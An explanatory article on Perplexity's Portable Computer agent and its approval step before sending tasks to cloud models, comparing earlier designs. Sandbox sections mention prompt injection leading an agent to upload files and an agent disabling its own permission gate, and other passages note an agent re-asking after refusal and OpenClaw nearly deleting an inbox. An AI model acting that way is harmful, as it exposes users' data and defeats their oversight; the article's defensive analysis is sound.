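# Perplexity's Portable Computer: the permission step before cloud use, and security critics' objections

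## What Portable Computer is and why a local agent needs the cloud

Portable Computer is an AI agent that runs on its user's own machine. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using files, tools and other software. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched Portable Computer with the chipmaker Nvidia on 25 August 2026. Most AI assistants run on a provider's servers, so users have to send their files there. Portable Computer instead starts every task on the user's hardware and asks permission before it sends any step to a stronger model in the cloud (Nuñez, 2026, *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*, reporting from the companies' press briefing).

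An agent running on a user's computer may ask permission to send data to the cloud. What the user controls by approving or refusing depends on what already runs locally and why the agent needs outside help.

### One task, step by step

At the briefing, Perplexity demonstrated the agent on a folder of investment papers and 1099s, the US tax forms that report income such as interest and dividends. With the user presented as a small investor, the agent went through each document and flagged unnecessary fees. Nvidia's *Sparks Fly* (2026) describes a larger version of this task, in which the agent works through two years of brokerage summaries, 1099s and tax returns, traces which holdings cause the most avoidable fees and tax, and cites the file and page for every figure.

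The user types an instruction. The harness, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory and runs its steps, puts that instruction into a prompt with a description of the available tools. It sends the prompt to the local model, which runs on the user's own hardware. A model only produces text and cannot open a file, so its first reply might be a request to list the folder. The harness lists the files, adds the list to the prompt and calls the model again. The next reply might be a request to open the first 1099, and the loop continues until the model writes its findings.

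The tools run inside a sandbox, an operating-system barrier that limits which files, processes and network addresses they can reach. In the tax example, it should let the agent read the folder but not, say, the user's saved passwords. Nuñez reports that Portable Computer's sandbox is always on and that the harness disables itself if the sandbox is unavailable. By contrast, many open-source harnesses run commands with the user's full permissions by default. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* welcomed the separation but asked for more detail on what the agent can reach and how users control its permissions. The request is fair because a sandbox blocks only what its rules exclude.

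Some of the papers may be missing from the folder, but the agent could fetch a missing statement from the user's email through a connector, a link that lets it read from or write to another service. At launch, Portable Computer had connectors for Gmail, Slack, Google Drive and GitHub. In a second demonstration, it analysed a start-up's user data locally and then posted the result to a Slack channel. "Local" describes only where the model runs, so information can leave the machine even when no cloud model takes part.

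Finally, the agent may reach a question that is too hard for the local model, such as how two years of reinvested dividends change the taxable gain on a fund. It can then propose a cloud escalation, which sends that one step to a frontier model (one of the most capable models, too large to run on a desktop). The agent adds the answer to the local task and resumes its loop.

None of these parts was new in August 2026. The hardware news site HotHardware divides any local set-up into a model, a server that runs it and a harness, and until then users mostly had to find, install and connect the pieces themselves. Perplexity put them into one download. By its account the software on the machine includes:

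- an orchestrator, which coordinates the work as a whole
- a planner, which breaks a job into steps
- a tool router, which matches a step to a tool
- a scheduler and a task queue, which settle when steps run and hold those still waiting
- a search index, for finding passages across the user's files

The models are also stored on the machine, so the whole tax folder job can run without a cloud model if the local model is good enough.

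### Models, hardware and first systems

Perplexity offered two models at launch. Qwen 3.8 27B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which anyone can download. It has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. PPLX 27B is the same model after further training by Perplexity on its own harness. Perplexity and Nvidia both said Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning would follow, and Tom's Guide reported that users would also be able to bring their own model. Quijano's *Nvidia and Perplexity partner to bring AI to local hardware* also lists an older and larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, which the other launch reports do not mention.

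Quijano, an analyst who attended the briefing, writes that the companies chose models small enough to fit into 24GB of graphics memory, a minimum that a wide range of Nvidia products meets. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54GB. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it needs about 13.5GB, which leaves roughly 10GB for everything the model is currently reading. HotHardware warns that a 24GB card leaves little room for long documents. In the demonstration, on a machine with 128GB of memory, Quijano saw the system using 80% of it, or roughly 102GB, so the papers and the running task can evidently need more memory than the model does.

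That machine was Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a 20-core processor, a Blackwell graphics chip and 128GB of shared memory. *Perplexity launches a local AI agent with zero token costs* (Gangwar, 2026) put the cost of such a set-up at about $5,000. The cheaper option is a Linux PC with an Nvidia RTX card that has at least 24GB of memory, such as the GeForce RTX 3090, 4090 or 5090.

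Accounts differ on whether the RTX cards worked on the first day. Nuñez and the technology site TechSpot reported that they did, but Nvidia called RTX support "coming soon" in its announcement that morning, and Gangwar wrote the same. By 3 September Nvidia was describing RTX cards on Linux as supported, so any gap lasted at most nine days. The DGX Spark is the only system that all the launch reports agree on. A Windows version with the same memory requirement came out in mid-September (Tom's Hardware, *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows*), and a local mode for Macs followed on 20 October (Voorhees, 2026, *Perplexity Computer’s Local-First Approach to Agents*).

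Users also need a paid Perplexity plan, even if they never use the cloud. Pro, Max and the two enterprise plans all qualify. Quijano lists Pro at $20 a month and Max at $200.

### Where the local model falls short

A model of this size can find a file, pull numbers out of a PDF or follow a simple series of steps. Tom's Guide doubts that it can match the reasoning of the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Perplexity's own research supports that doubt. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, the local Qwen model completed 59.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 82.4%. When Perplexity let the local model consult Opus as an adviser, its score rose to 73%, closing more than half of the gap. Command-line work is only an indirect guide to reading tax papers, but the result makes a good case for letting the local model ask for help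 now and then instead of handing the whole job to the cloud.

The second shortcoming is that a model's training data ends at a certain date, which better reasoning would not fix. The model lacks later facts, such as what a fund charges this month or whether a tax threshold has changed. The agent has to search the web for these, and Gangwar reports that it asks the user first, as it does before using a cloud model. The search terms can reveal private information, because a query about a particular fund's fees suggests that the user owns it.

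The third limit is the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. It is measured in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word, and it has to hold the instructions, the tool descriptions, the documents and the record of the task so far. Nuñez gives the advertised window of Qwen 3.8 27B as 260,000 tokens and SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026) gives 256,000, probably two roundings of the same figure. Perplexity found in its own tests that the model had trouble beyond about 100,000 tokens.

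The usable window is therefore less than half the advertised one. If a dense page of figures takes 1,000 tokens, a hundred pages fill it, and two years of brokerage statements can run longer than that.

### How the harness compensates

Perplexity published a research paper with the launch. Its main argument, as Nuñez summarises it, is that developers should design a small model and its harness together. General-purpose harnesses are designed for frontier models, which can absorb very long prompts, choose among many tools and plan far ahead, and a small model performs worse under the same demands.

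Perplexity therefore kept the harness sparse, with short standing instructions and few core tools. Other abilities come as "skills", packages of instructions and other files that the harness loads when a task needs them and removes afterwards. A data analysis skill takes up no room while the agent is only opening PDFs. Perplexity also rebuilt popular connectors, including those for Gmail and GitHub, as compact command-line tools. These connectors usually run as MCP servers, which follow a common standard for linking models to outside tools but use many tokens.

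If a task still grows too long, the harness compacts it, which SiliconANGLE describes as summarising long prompts to bring them below 100,000 tokens. In the tax example, a summary may keep a fund's total fees but drop the line on page 14 that explains them, and if the user wants a citation for every figure, the agent has to reopen the file. The harness also monitors the health of a task and checks answers for accuracy. These checks may catch a skipped document or a sum that does not add up, but they cannot supply a tax rule that the model never learned.

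To measure the effect, Perplexity built the Local Knowledge Work Bench, a set of 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation. It compared its harness with two others, Pi and Hermes, running all three on the same Qwen model. TechSpot published the scores, along with results from BrowseComp, which tests web research, and ParseBench-100, which tests document reading.

| Test | Portable Computer | Pi | Hermes |
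|---|---|---|---|
| Local Knowledge Work Bench | 82.6% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| BrowseComp | 66.7% | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| ParseBench-100 | 65.1% | 13.9% | 34.6% |

Replacing the standard model with PPLX 27B raised the score on the Local Knowledge Work Bench to 85.4% and increased token use by about 30%, from 520,000 to 678,000.

The headline comparison deserves some caution because Perplexity wrote the tasks, ran the test and sells the product that won. The lead over Pi was five percentage points on 53 tasks, which is fewer than three tasks, and it could shrink or vanish on a different set. The gaps on the other two tests are much wider, and the one on reading documents matters most for a folder of tax forms. The harness probably does help, but the agent still fell about a third short of a full score on ParseBench-100, so an investor would want to check its figures against the forms.

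### Data and money

A user deciding whether to send a task to the cloud has two things to protect, and the first is their data. A tax folder holds names, addresses, taxpayer numbers, account numbers and a fairly complete picture of what someone owns and earns. As long as the work stays on the machine, no cloud provider receives any of this data.

Working locally also saves money, because Perplexity's cloud agent charges credits for its work and local work uses none. During the tax demonstration, the counter that normally shows the running cost stayed at zero. Steps sent to a frontier model do use credits. In one coding benchmark, Perplexity estimated the cost at $0.415 per task when the local model called Claude Opus 5 only for the harder parts, compared with $0.65 when Opus did everything. That saving of about 36% matters mainly to people who run many tasks a day.

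The cost of sending data to the cloud often doesn't reflect how private the data is. A long question about a fund's public prospectus may use many credits and reveal almost nothing, while a single line copied from a tax return costs almost nothing to send but may be the most private thing in the folder.

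## How Perplexity's agents handled approval from February to July 2026

Perplexity released its agent Computer on 25 February 2026, six months before Portable Computer. Computer ran entirely in the cloud, so users could not keep a task on their own machine. Perplexity presented two more designs before August. Each changed what leaves the user's machine and who decides this, but the approval prompts were not always about data.

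### Computer: the whole task in the cloud

A user gives Computer a goal, and the software breaks it into parts and assigns each one to a suitable model. VentureBeat's *Perplexity launches Computer AI agent that coordinates 19 models* gives the example of a week in Japan with flights under $1,200 and a full itinerary. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated the work and wrote code, Google's Gemini did the deep research, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 handled long texts and broad web searches, though users could change these assignments. Perplexity announced more than 400 connections to other apps, according to heise online's *Perplexity AI*, but it gave the agent no access to the user's own system.

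An investor with a tax folder would therefore have to upload the papers, or connect an online account that holds them, before Computer could start. This is the user's only chance to decide whether to share the data, and the decision covers every page at once. The software then chooses which company's model works on which part. Perplexity says Computer can run for long periods and returns to the user only when it needs input.

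Perplexity defended this arrangement as the safer one. The open-source agent OpenClaw, which had become popular earlier that month, typically runs on the user's own computer with broad access to files, passwords and settings. Goldman (2026) reports in *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* that Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, compared this approach to malware because such an agent can so easily damage or expose data. Computer, by contrast, worked in a sandbox on remote servers, where a failure could not spread to the user's device.

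The argument holds for the device but not for everything the agent can reach. VentureBeat reports that Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, had to run to her Mac mini to stop OpenClaw from deleting her whole inbox. An inbox is usually stored on a mail provider's servers, so a cloud agent with permission to manage it could also delete everything in it. The sandbox also doesn't keep the tax papers private from Perplexity, which runs it.

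### Personal Computer: local files, remote models

Two weeks later, on 11 March, Perplexity announced Personal Computer at its first developer conference. The software runs around the clock on a Mac mini that the user supplies. According to The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026), it can access local files, apps and open sessions, as well as services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It can watch for an event and start work while nobody is there, and the user can direct it from any other device.

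This was much the same access that Srinivas had just compared to malware, and Perplexity added controls to address that concern. The agent needs explicit approval for sensitive actions, every session produces a full log, and a kill switch stops the agent immediately. Neowin's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer* (2026) reports the company's claim that the approvals make the agent more secure than OpenClaw. When the software came out on 16 April, MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026) added that the agent creates files in a sandbox and that users can reverse its actions.

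The models still ran in the cloud. Neowin describes a hybrid in which planning and reasoning happen there while the agent accesses the Mac. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity wants Mac mini to be your AI project manager* notes that this affects privacy because the user's files and tasks pass through Perplexity's infrastructure.

According to heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable*, users setting up the software give it access to the Mac's accessibility features, which it uses to operate other apps, and choose the folders it may work with. Perplexity also wanted access to a connected phone, for example to confirm two-factor log-ins, which heise online considered probably the most dangerous step. A two-factor log-in requires confirmation on a second device, so that control of the computer alone is not enough to get into an account. Letting the agent confirm the log-in itself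 largely removes that protection.

### Approving an action and approving a transfer

Suppose the investor asks Personal Computer to find unnecessary fees in the tax folder and write to the fund company about them. The software on the Mac mini opens the papers and sends their text to Perplexity's servers, because the models run there. The models find the fees and draft an email. Sending an email in someone's name is presumably a sensitive action, so the agent stops and asks for approval. If the investor refuses, the fund company receives nothing, but the text of the tax papers has already gone to Perplexity's servers.

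The prompt in this example is an approval of an action, because it controls what the agent does to files, accounts and other people. An approval of a transfer would control which text leaves the machine for a model elsewhere to read. Either kind of approval can exist without the other. When a cloud model works out the taxable gain on a fund, it changes no file and sends no message, so a check on actions lets the request through. A check on transfers would not stop an agent that runs wholly on the user's machine from deleting the tax folder, since nothing is transmitted.

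The two overlap when the action itself sends information, as an email or a Slack post does. An action prompt can then keep the information from reaching the recipient, but it doesn't stop the usually larger amount of text that has to leave the machine before the agent can write the email. To write the fund company a few lines about fees, the agent might send the models two years of statements.

Personal Computer's other controls had the same limit. The log recorded what the agent did, and the kill switch prevented further steps. Reversing an action could put a moved file back in its folder, but it could not take back a tax return already sent to a server. The closest thing to a control over data was the choice of folders during set-up. That control was coarse, because a folder of tax forms might hold both a public prospectus and a page of account numbers.

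Cult of Mac objected that the log and the kill switch leave it to the user to watch for problems. This is a strong objection because the product's selling point is that it works while the user is away. Cult of Mac advised people who care about privacy to consider waiting for independent security audits and clearer documents on data handling.

### The June orchestrator: software chooses what leaves

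On 2 June, at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, Srinivas joined Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, on stage to show what Perplexity called a hybrid inference orchestrator. Inference means running a trained model. The orchestrator uses automatic routing. A small model on the user's laptop assesses each part of a task, and the software then decides, without asking the user, whether to keep that part on the laptop or send it to a frontier model in the cloud.

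In the demonstration recorded in the transcript of Intel's *COMPUTEX 2026 CEO Keynote* (2026), Srinivas played an associate at a private equity firm who wanted to know whether a private company was worth $1.1 billion. The associate gave the agent the confidential papers of "Project Falcon", which included a non-disclosure agreement, a financial model of the buyout, a whiteboard diagram and transcripts in two languages. The local model read the files and separated the sensitive material from the rest. Computer then determined what should leave the laptop, while cloud agents gathered outside research, and the task ended with a report and supporting data. Srinivas never mentioned a prompt to the user.

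*Intel Computex 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (ServeTheHome, 2026) and *Intel's COMPUTEX Keynote Reframes an Iconic Company as a Silicon-to-Systems AI Lab* (Burke, 2026) describe the sorting the same way. The test was easy, though, because a non-disclosure agreement strongly suggests that the papers around it are confidential, and most private documents have no such label.

The cloud agents' searches could also expose the deal. For example, a search for the prices of comparable companies might reveal the target's industry, size and country, so the software would have to check the wording of each request as well as the files it is based on.

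The routing also depends on difficulty. The Next Web's *Perplexity built an “air-traffic controller”* lists summaries, formatting and light classification as work for the PC, and multi-step reasoning or searches across large datasets as work for the cloud. This split works well for most jobs involving the tax folder. The laptop can sort the forms by year, and a cloud model can analyse a long public prospectus. Calculating the taxable gain after two years of reinvested dividends is harder to assign, because the question is both private and too difficult for a small model.

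Reports differ on whether the orchestrator would ask users before sending their tasks to the cloud. The Next Web calls the routing invisible to the user. A MarkTechPost article that gmagazine (2026) reposted says the system is designed to ask permission before it sends sensitive tasks to the cloud, and The Executive Brief's *Perplexity’s Aravind Srinivas pushes AI routing onto the PC* (2026) repeats that Perplexity reportedly planned this. Both accounts could be true if routing was to be silent for ordinary work, with a prompt for anything the local model marked as sensitive. In that case, if the model failed to mark a private page as sensitive, the system would send it to the cloud without asking the user.

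### Whether to ask

Perplexity said it split tasks partly to balance the conflicting demands of accuracy, privacy and cost. Accuracy requires the strongest models, privacy requires local processing, and controlling cost requires using a large model only where a small one fails. Srinivas particularly emphasized cost at Computex, saying that some customers were spending half a billion dollars a month on AI.

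Independent work supports the cost argument. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, found that a router between local and cloud models cut energy, computation and cost by 60–80% compared with running everything in the cloud. Local chips were still less efficient on the same workload, by a factor of 1.4 to 7.4. The saving came mainly from sending easier queries to local models.

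That is a good reason to choose a model for each step, but a weaker reason to do so without telling the user, because software could pick the cheapest suitable model and still wait for approval before anything left the machine. A better argument for not asking is that a long task may move between laptop and cloud many times, and an overnight job would stall at the first unanswered prompt. Users also often can't tell how hard a step is for a small model, so they may refuse help that the task needs or approve help that it doesn't.

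The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system* reports the company's argument that it has a natural incentive to be efficient because it earns money from correct answers, not from heavy use of computing power. This is only partly convincing, since Perplexity had begun in February to charge for Computer's work in credits. The Next Web notes that Perplexity has a more direct incentive, because work done on users' PCs lowers its server costs. That incentive also favours privacy on easy tasks, but not on hard ones, where a better answer depends on sending more to the cloud.

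The case against silent routing is that outsiders could check little about how it worked. Riethmüller pointed out in *Perplexity automatically distributes AI computing power between device and cloud* that Perplexity had not explained how the local model recognises sensitive data, or which metadata (information about a task, such as its time or a file's name) might still reach its servers. She concluded that nobody could judge the privacy promise in everyday use until the company published technical documentation.

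Misjudging how hard a step is also does less harm than misjudging whether it is private. If the software sends an easy, harmless step to the cloud, someone pays slightly more than necessary. If it keeps a hard step on the laptop, the answer may be poor, but the user can try again. The user can't take back a private page sent to the cloud by mistake, and under silent routing has no reason to suspect it was sent. For material like a tax return, this seems to matter more than the convenience of working without interruption.

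### The July release

The Decoder reported that Perplexity planned to add the orchestrator to Personal Computer starting in July. According to MarkTechPost, it was expected on Windows first. Intel's *Computex 2026* (2026) said the capability shown on stage was available only on Intel processors and in Perplexity's Windows app, although Srinivas said the underlying system could run on other makers' chips.

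It apparently did not ship in July. In *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*, Bonifacic (2026) reported the release of a product of this kind on 1 September. In *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac*, Sellers (2026) repeats Perplexity's description of it as the first hybrid inference orchestrator and says it was "debuting on Apple silicon", the chips in Apple's own computers. That would make little sense if Windows users had already had it for a month or more.

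Portable Computer, with its rule of asking first, therefore reached users a week earlier. The three earlier designs compare as follows:

| Design | Where the models run | What leaves the machine | Who decides what leaves | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer (February) | In the cloud | Everything the user uploads | The user, before the task starts | No fixed list; the agent asks when it needs input |
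| Personal Computer (March) | In the cloud | Text from the files a task needs | The user, by choosing folders; then the agent | Sensitive actions |
| Hybrid orchestrator (shown in June) | A small model on the PC, frontier models in the cloud | Parts that the software routes to the cloud | The software, using the local model's assessment | By some reports, sending sensitive parts to the cloud |

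## How the permission gate worked at launch in August 2026

Portable Computer divided work between the user's machine and the cloud as the June orchestrator did, but the user had to agree before the agent sent a hard step to a cloud model. The permission gate consisted of the checks and the prompt between the local agent and the cloud. It controlled the transfer of text, whereas Personal Computer's prompts controlled actions.

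### From a hard step to an answer

The gate applies only if the user has enabled cloud escalation. Zeeb (2026), in *Official Perplexity Computer Breakdown (2026)*, describes escalation as opt-in, with a separate approval for each step. Zeeb writes for Vellum, which offers a rival assistant, and worked from Perplexity's launch post and press coverage. If users leave escalation off, the local model handles every step.

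With escalation on, the local model works on the task until it reaches a step it can't handle reliably. The software then asks the user whether to send that step to the cloud. Users don't write rules for when it asks or choose a privacy mode, according to Tom's Guide.

The gate therefore depends on a small model detecting when a task is too hard for it. If the model gets the taxable gain on a fund wrong without flagging any uncertainty, no prompt appears and the wrong figure goes into the report. If no prompts appear all afternoon, the papers may have been easy or the model may have been overconfident.

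When the model needs help, the harness assembles the outbound context, the text that will leave the machine if the user approves. It selects what seems relevant to the question, because the cloud model won't receive the rest of the conversation. Each extra line may improve the advice but also gives the cloud model more information about the user.

A small model called a personal-information classifier then marks names, account numbers and similar details in the text. Perplexity says the user next sees exactly what would leave the machine. Most permission prompts show much less detail. On a phone, for example, a user may decide whether an app can read their contacts without seeing a list of the contacts it will copy.

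If the user agrees, the text goes to one of more than 15 frontier models, according to Nvidia. The cloud model acts only as an adviser that receives and returns text, and it can't open files, run commands or use any of the agent's tools. If it needs a purchase date that the harness left out, it can only point out the gap, and the local model would then need a second approval to send the date.

The harness adds the advice to the local model's prompt, and work resumes on the machine. The cloud model never accesses the files, but its mistakes can still end up in them. Because the local model couldn't do the step itself, it may not detect an error in the advice, such as the use of the wrong tax rule.

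### Does the classifier block or only warn?

Accounts differ on what happens to the details that the classifier flags. Zeeb writes that the check "blocks flagged content from upload", which would mean that the user could not send a flagged account number through the gate even if they wanted to. According to other launch coverage, Perplexity says only that the classifier runs and that the user sees the text. In that case, the flags would be a warning that the user could ignore.

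The warning seems more likely. Zeeb's sentence also says that the agent sends "text guidance" to the cloud in place of full documents, but the guidance is what the cloud sends back. That suggests Zeeb was summarizing the process loosely, and elsewhere the same article mentions only a check before upload. Android Authority later reported that Perplexity's Mac version let users keep private files local or upload everything anyway. Perplexity could have blocked flagged text in August and dropped the block a few weeks later, but that would be an odd change for a product marketed on privacy.

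A block would protect someone who approves in a hurry, but it would also get in the way of legitimate requests, such as help with a letter that has to name the user's accountant. Neither version stops a private detail that the classifier misses.

### An invented example

Suppose Ruth Pellow, an invented investor, asks the agent to go through her tax folder and find unnecessary fees. It finds an expensive fund, but the local model can't work out whether selling it would cost more in tax than it saves in fees. The agent asks to consult a cloud model and shows her this outbound context, which is also invented:

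> Ruth Pellow (account 4471-902836) holds the Larkmoor Growth Fund in a taxable account. The holding is worth $88,000 and cost $64,300, including reinvested dividends. The fund charges 0.95% a year, and a comparable index fund charges 0.05%. She bought it with money from the sale of the family bakery in Alder Falls. She expects to sell in April as part of her divorce settlement. Should she move to the cheaper fund now?

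The question is reasonable to send. Moving to the index fund would save about $792 a year in fees, but selling would produce a taxable gain of $23,700. At a tax rate of 15%, she would owe $3,555, or about four and a half years of those savings. If she has to sell in April anyway, she will owe tax on the gain whether or not she switches first, so the adviser needs to know when she plans to sell.

It doesn't need much of the rest:

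| Detail | Would the classifier flag it? | Does the adviser need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and account number | Yes | No |
| Sale of the bakery in Alder Falls | Perhaps the place name | No |
| Divorce | Probably not | No |
| Fund's name | Probably not | No, since the text gives its fees |
| Value, cost and fees | Probably not | Yes |
| Plan to sell in April | Probably not | Yes |

A classifier of this kind looks for certain types of detail, and names and account numbers are the easiest to recognise. "Divorce" is an ordinary word, yet it may be the detail Pellow least wants to share. The sentence about the bakery contains no personal name, but anyone from Alder Falls could probably work out whose money it was.

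Pellow can catch both because she knows what they mean. She can also see that the question would work just as well in a shorter form:

> A fund in a taxable account is worth $88,000 and cost $64,300. It charges 0.95% a year, and a comparable index fund charges 0.05%. The owner expects to sell in April. Should the owner switch now?

The launch coverage doesn't mention a way to edit the text inside the prompt. If there is none, Pellow has to refuse and tell the agent to ask again without the personal details. That takes little effort for one question, but she has to think of it herself, since the prompt shows only two answers.

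Even the short version isn't anonymous to Perplexity, which can presumably tell who sent the question because escalations use credits from a paid account. If another company runs the model, removing the name may still hide the sender's identity from that company, as long as Perplexity doesn't pass on the account details.

Pellow can't tell from the prompt whether the local model could have answered with another attempt, or how long the recipient will keep her text. She also has to trust that the machine sends exactly the text it shows her. Zeeb points out that Portable Computer is closed source, so outsiders can't audit the classifier, the sandbox or the orchestrator. Vellum's product is open source, which gives Zeeb a commercial reason to raise this, but the point is correct. Pellow could monitor her network to see when the machine contacts Perplexity, but encryption would normally hide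 what it sends.

### One approval, one transfer

If Pellow approves the fund question, she approves only that transfer. Approving a harmless question about a public prospectus doesn't permit sending a page of her tax return. The next hard step needs a new approval, even within the same task, and no approval carries over to a later session. This gives her much finer control than choosing folders does in Personal Computer.

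The permission step causes interruptions that silent routing would have avoided. In its launch notice, Nvidia recommended the DGX Spark for round-the-clock operation and "long-running autonomous agents", but an agent that needs approval overnight has to wait or continue without the cloud's help.

Separate approvals also make it easy to overlook how much a user has revealed in total. Pellow might send the short version of her fund question in the morning and ask in the afternoon how a divorce affects the tax on investments. Neither text reveals much by itself, but both come from her account on the same day, and together they reveal roughly what the longer version would have.

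The gate also accepts an answer from whoever is at the keyboard. That works for Pellow, who owns the papers, but critics soon objected that an employer may not want each employee to decide whether to allow cloud use.

### After a refusal

A refusal stops the transfer but doesn't have to end the task. The files, the tools and the record of the work so far are on the user's machine, so the local model can try the step itself or move on to the next paper. Quijano got the same general impression from the press briefing, that users control how much runs locally and when the agent uses the cloud.

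The coverage doesn't describe what the agent then does about the unanswered question. It could try again with a shorter text, leave the figure blank or fill in its best guess. Pellow would notice a blank in the tax report and could ask an accountant, but a guess would look like any other number. It's also unclear whether the agent can repeat a request that the user has refused. If it can, it has several chances to get approval.

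### Does a web search need approval?

On balance, the permission step covered web searches at launch. The technology site tbreak lists Perplexity's search and its "wide and deep research", along with cloud models, as things the agent can escalate to, and says the agent asks permission before anything leaves the machine. Gangwar also reports that the agent asks before it searches. Tom's Guide lists web search among the agent's ordinary abilities, next to reading PDFs, and does not mention a prompt. HotHardware gives a similar list but adds that the agent does these things "with human supervision". Neither list contradicts tbreak, since an ordinary ability can still need approval.

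The scope of one approval is less clear. For a single search, the agent can show the user the exact words it would send. But a deep research job may involve dozens of searches, and the agent writes each one after reading the results of the last, so most of the text it will send doesn't exist when the job starts. The user must either approve the whole job in advance, without seeing the searches, or answer a prompt for every one.

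Perplexity's testers presumably gave permission in advance or switched the prompts off when they ran the BrowseComp test. Its questions often take many searches to answer, and anyone is unlikely to have approved each search by hand. That would be harmless with public test questions, but in Pellow's case, a series of searches about the Larkmoor fund, divorce and capital gains could reveal nearly as much as the text she refused to send.

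### Why the gate needs the sandbox

The gate covers only the requests that the harness sends to a cloud model. The agent's tools could send data off the machine in other ways. Portable Computer can run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, and a single command can upload a file to any web address. If nothing restricted these commands, the agent could upload the whole tax folder without the user seeing a permission prompt.

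It wouldn't take a malicious model to do this. The model might upload a file to an online converter because it can't read the format, or follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. The sandbox is there to stop the command in either case. It sets limits of three kinds:

- **Processes:** which programs the tools can start or interfere with. The agent may need a program that reads PDFs, but it has no reason to touch the user's password manager.
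- **Paths:** which files and folders the tools can reach. In Pellow's case that should mean the tax folder and a place to save the report.
- **Network:** which addresses the tools can contact. SiliconANGLE reports that the software blocks unauthorised connections, which should stop the upload to the converter.

The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. A prompt instruction never to upload files may work most of the time, but a blocked connection fails no matter why the model attempted it.

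The limit on paths also helps protect the gate itself. The setting that enables cloud escalation has to be stored on the machine. If the agent's tools could change that file or the program that shows the prompt, the agent could in principle switch off its own gate. A well-built sandbox would stop the tools from changing those files, but the launch coverage doesn't list which files Portable Computer protects.

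A sandbox can also fail to start, for instance because the operating system lacks a feature it needs. Nuñez reports that Portable Computer's harness then disables itself, whereas many programs would carry on without the sandbox. Another account says that only the tools stop working. The result is much the same, because an agent without tools can't open or upload a tax form. Stopping is the right choice for a product that makes promises about privacy, because it alerts the user to a problem they might otherwise never notice.

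The network limit has a weakness that is hard to avoid, because the Gmail and GitHub connectors have to reach Google's and GitHub's servers to work. If a rule only lists permitted addresses, an agent that can fetch a brokerage statement from Gmail can also email it to a stranger. To prevent that, the software would have to check what each request does as well as where it goes.

### What can leave by another route

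The Slack post in Perplexity's launch demonstration sent the agent's findings to Slack's servers and to everyone in the channel. Nvidia presents such posts as routine work, and its list of uses also includes correcting documents and submitting the changes to GitHub.

The reports don't make clear whether the agent asks permission before it posts to Slack. SiliconANGLE writes that it asks before sending data to "external tools", directly after a sentence about GitHub and other connected services, which suggests that the term includes connectors. TechSpot reports that Perplexity's Nate Kupp promised the app will ask for consent before it sends any data to the cloud. Taken literally, that covers Slack too, but Kupp was talking about frontier models. In the demonstration, the user's original instruction included the request to post, and the software may treat such a request as consent.

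An instruction of that kind is weaker than the approval the gate asks for, because the user gives it before the agent has written a message to read. The descriptions of the classifier also cover only text on its way to a cloud model. If Pellow told the agent to send its findings to her accountant's Slack channel, it could include her account number and mention the divorce without a check. Other members of the channel could then see details that perhaps only her accountant needs.

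Nvidia says the agent can find avoidable fees in two years of tax papers "without a document ever reaching a chatbot". That can be true even if the most important figures from those documents appear in a Slack post or an approved question. Such a summary can be as sensitive as the documents themselves.

Several less obvious routes remain:

- Users can switch from the local model to a cloud model for complex work, according to Nvidia. If a cloud model runs the whole task, it has to read whatever the task requires, and approving one short text no longer offers much protection.
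- Tom's Guide reports that users will be able to bring their own inference server, the program that runs the model. If that program is on another computer, the harness has to send it every prompt, including the text of the documents.
- If the agent saves its report in a folder that the user's computer copies to an online storage service, the report goes there too.
- The app presumably contacts Perplexity to confirm the user's subscription and count credits. Those messages needn't contain any documents, but they could show when and how often someone uses the agent.

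According to tbreak, Portable Computer uses an Nvidia model to turn speech into text on the machine, rather than sending recordings to a server as many voice assistants do.

### What approval buys

The best evidence on the value of a yes comes from Perplexity's results on Terminal Bench 2.1, the test of command-line tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Cloud cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 59.6% | Almost nothing |
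| Local model with Claude Opus 5 as adviser | 73.0% | About $0.415 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | About $0.65 |

Advice closes about 59% of the gap between the local model and Opus (13.4 of 22.8 percentage points), at about 64% of the cost of using Opus throughout.

Over 100 runs, advice costs $41.50 and leads to about 13 more completed tasks, or roughly $3.10 for each. Using Opus for everything costs $65 and adds about 23, or $2.85 for each, so it is slightly better for someone who cares only about the price per extra completed task. The stronger reason to prefer advice is privacy, because the adviser receives selected text, while a cloud model in charge of the task reads everything it works on.

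Advice costs nearly two-thirds as much as having Opus do the entire job, so the local model is probably sending more than one short question per task. It may be asking often or sending long passages. In ordinary use, each request would need an approval. The score of 73.0% presumably assumes that every request went through, so users who refuse some should expect a result closer to that of the local model alone.

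Even with advice, the local model doesn't perform as well as its adviser. Opus alone completed 9.4 percentage points more of the tasks than the pair did. The local model may sometimes have failed to realise that it needed help, left out something the adviser had to know, or failed to carry out good advice. A user can't fix any of these problems by approving cloud use more readily.

Still, the timing of the prompt favours approval. The agent may have worked on the folder for an hour before getting stuck, so refusing seems to risk wasting that work. The benefit of agreeing is immediate, and the price is likely to be well under a dollar. Any harm to the user's privacy would come later, if at all, and the user might never trace it to this decision. Approving is also less work than reading a long passage and asking the agent for a shorter one.

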